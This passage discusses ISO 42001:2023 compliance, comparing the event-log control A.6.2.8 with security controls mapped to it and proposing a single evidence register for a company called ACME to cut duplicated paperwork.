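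Open Security Architecture's *ISO 42001:2023 Control Mappings*, a community project, links seven security controls to the event-log control A.6.2.8, including one on protecting audit records. A.6.2.8 itself requires only a decision about when to keep logs. A company that already meets the seven security controls probably does more than A.6.2.8 requires, but meeting A.6.2.8 alone may leave a company's logs unprotected.

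The complaint about paperwork is therefore fair when it comes to policies and descriptions. ACME shouldn't have to write five accounts of who approves a release. It could keep one register of evidence that lists each record's date, system version, method and owner, along with the requirements it supports. The measurements, such as planting leaks or reconciling the log with the supplier's invoice, take the most work. The schemes duplicate little of that work because most of them don't specifically require it.
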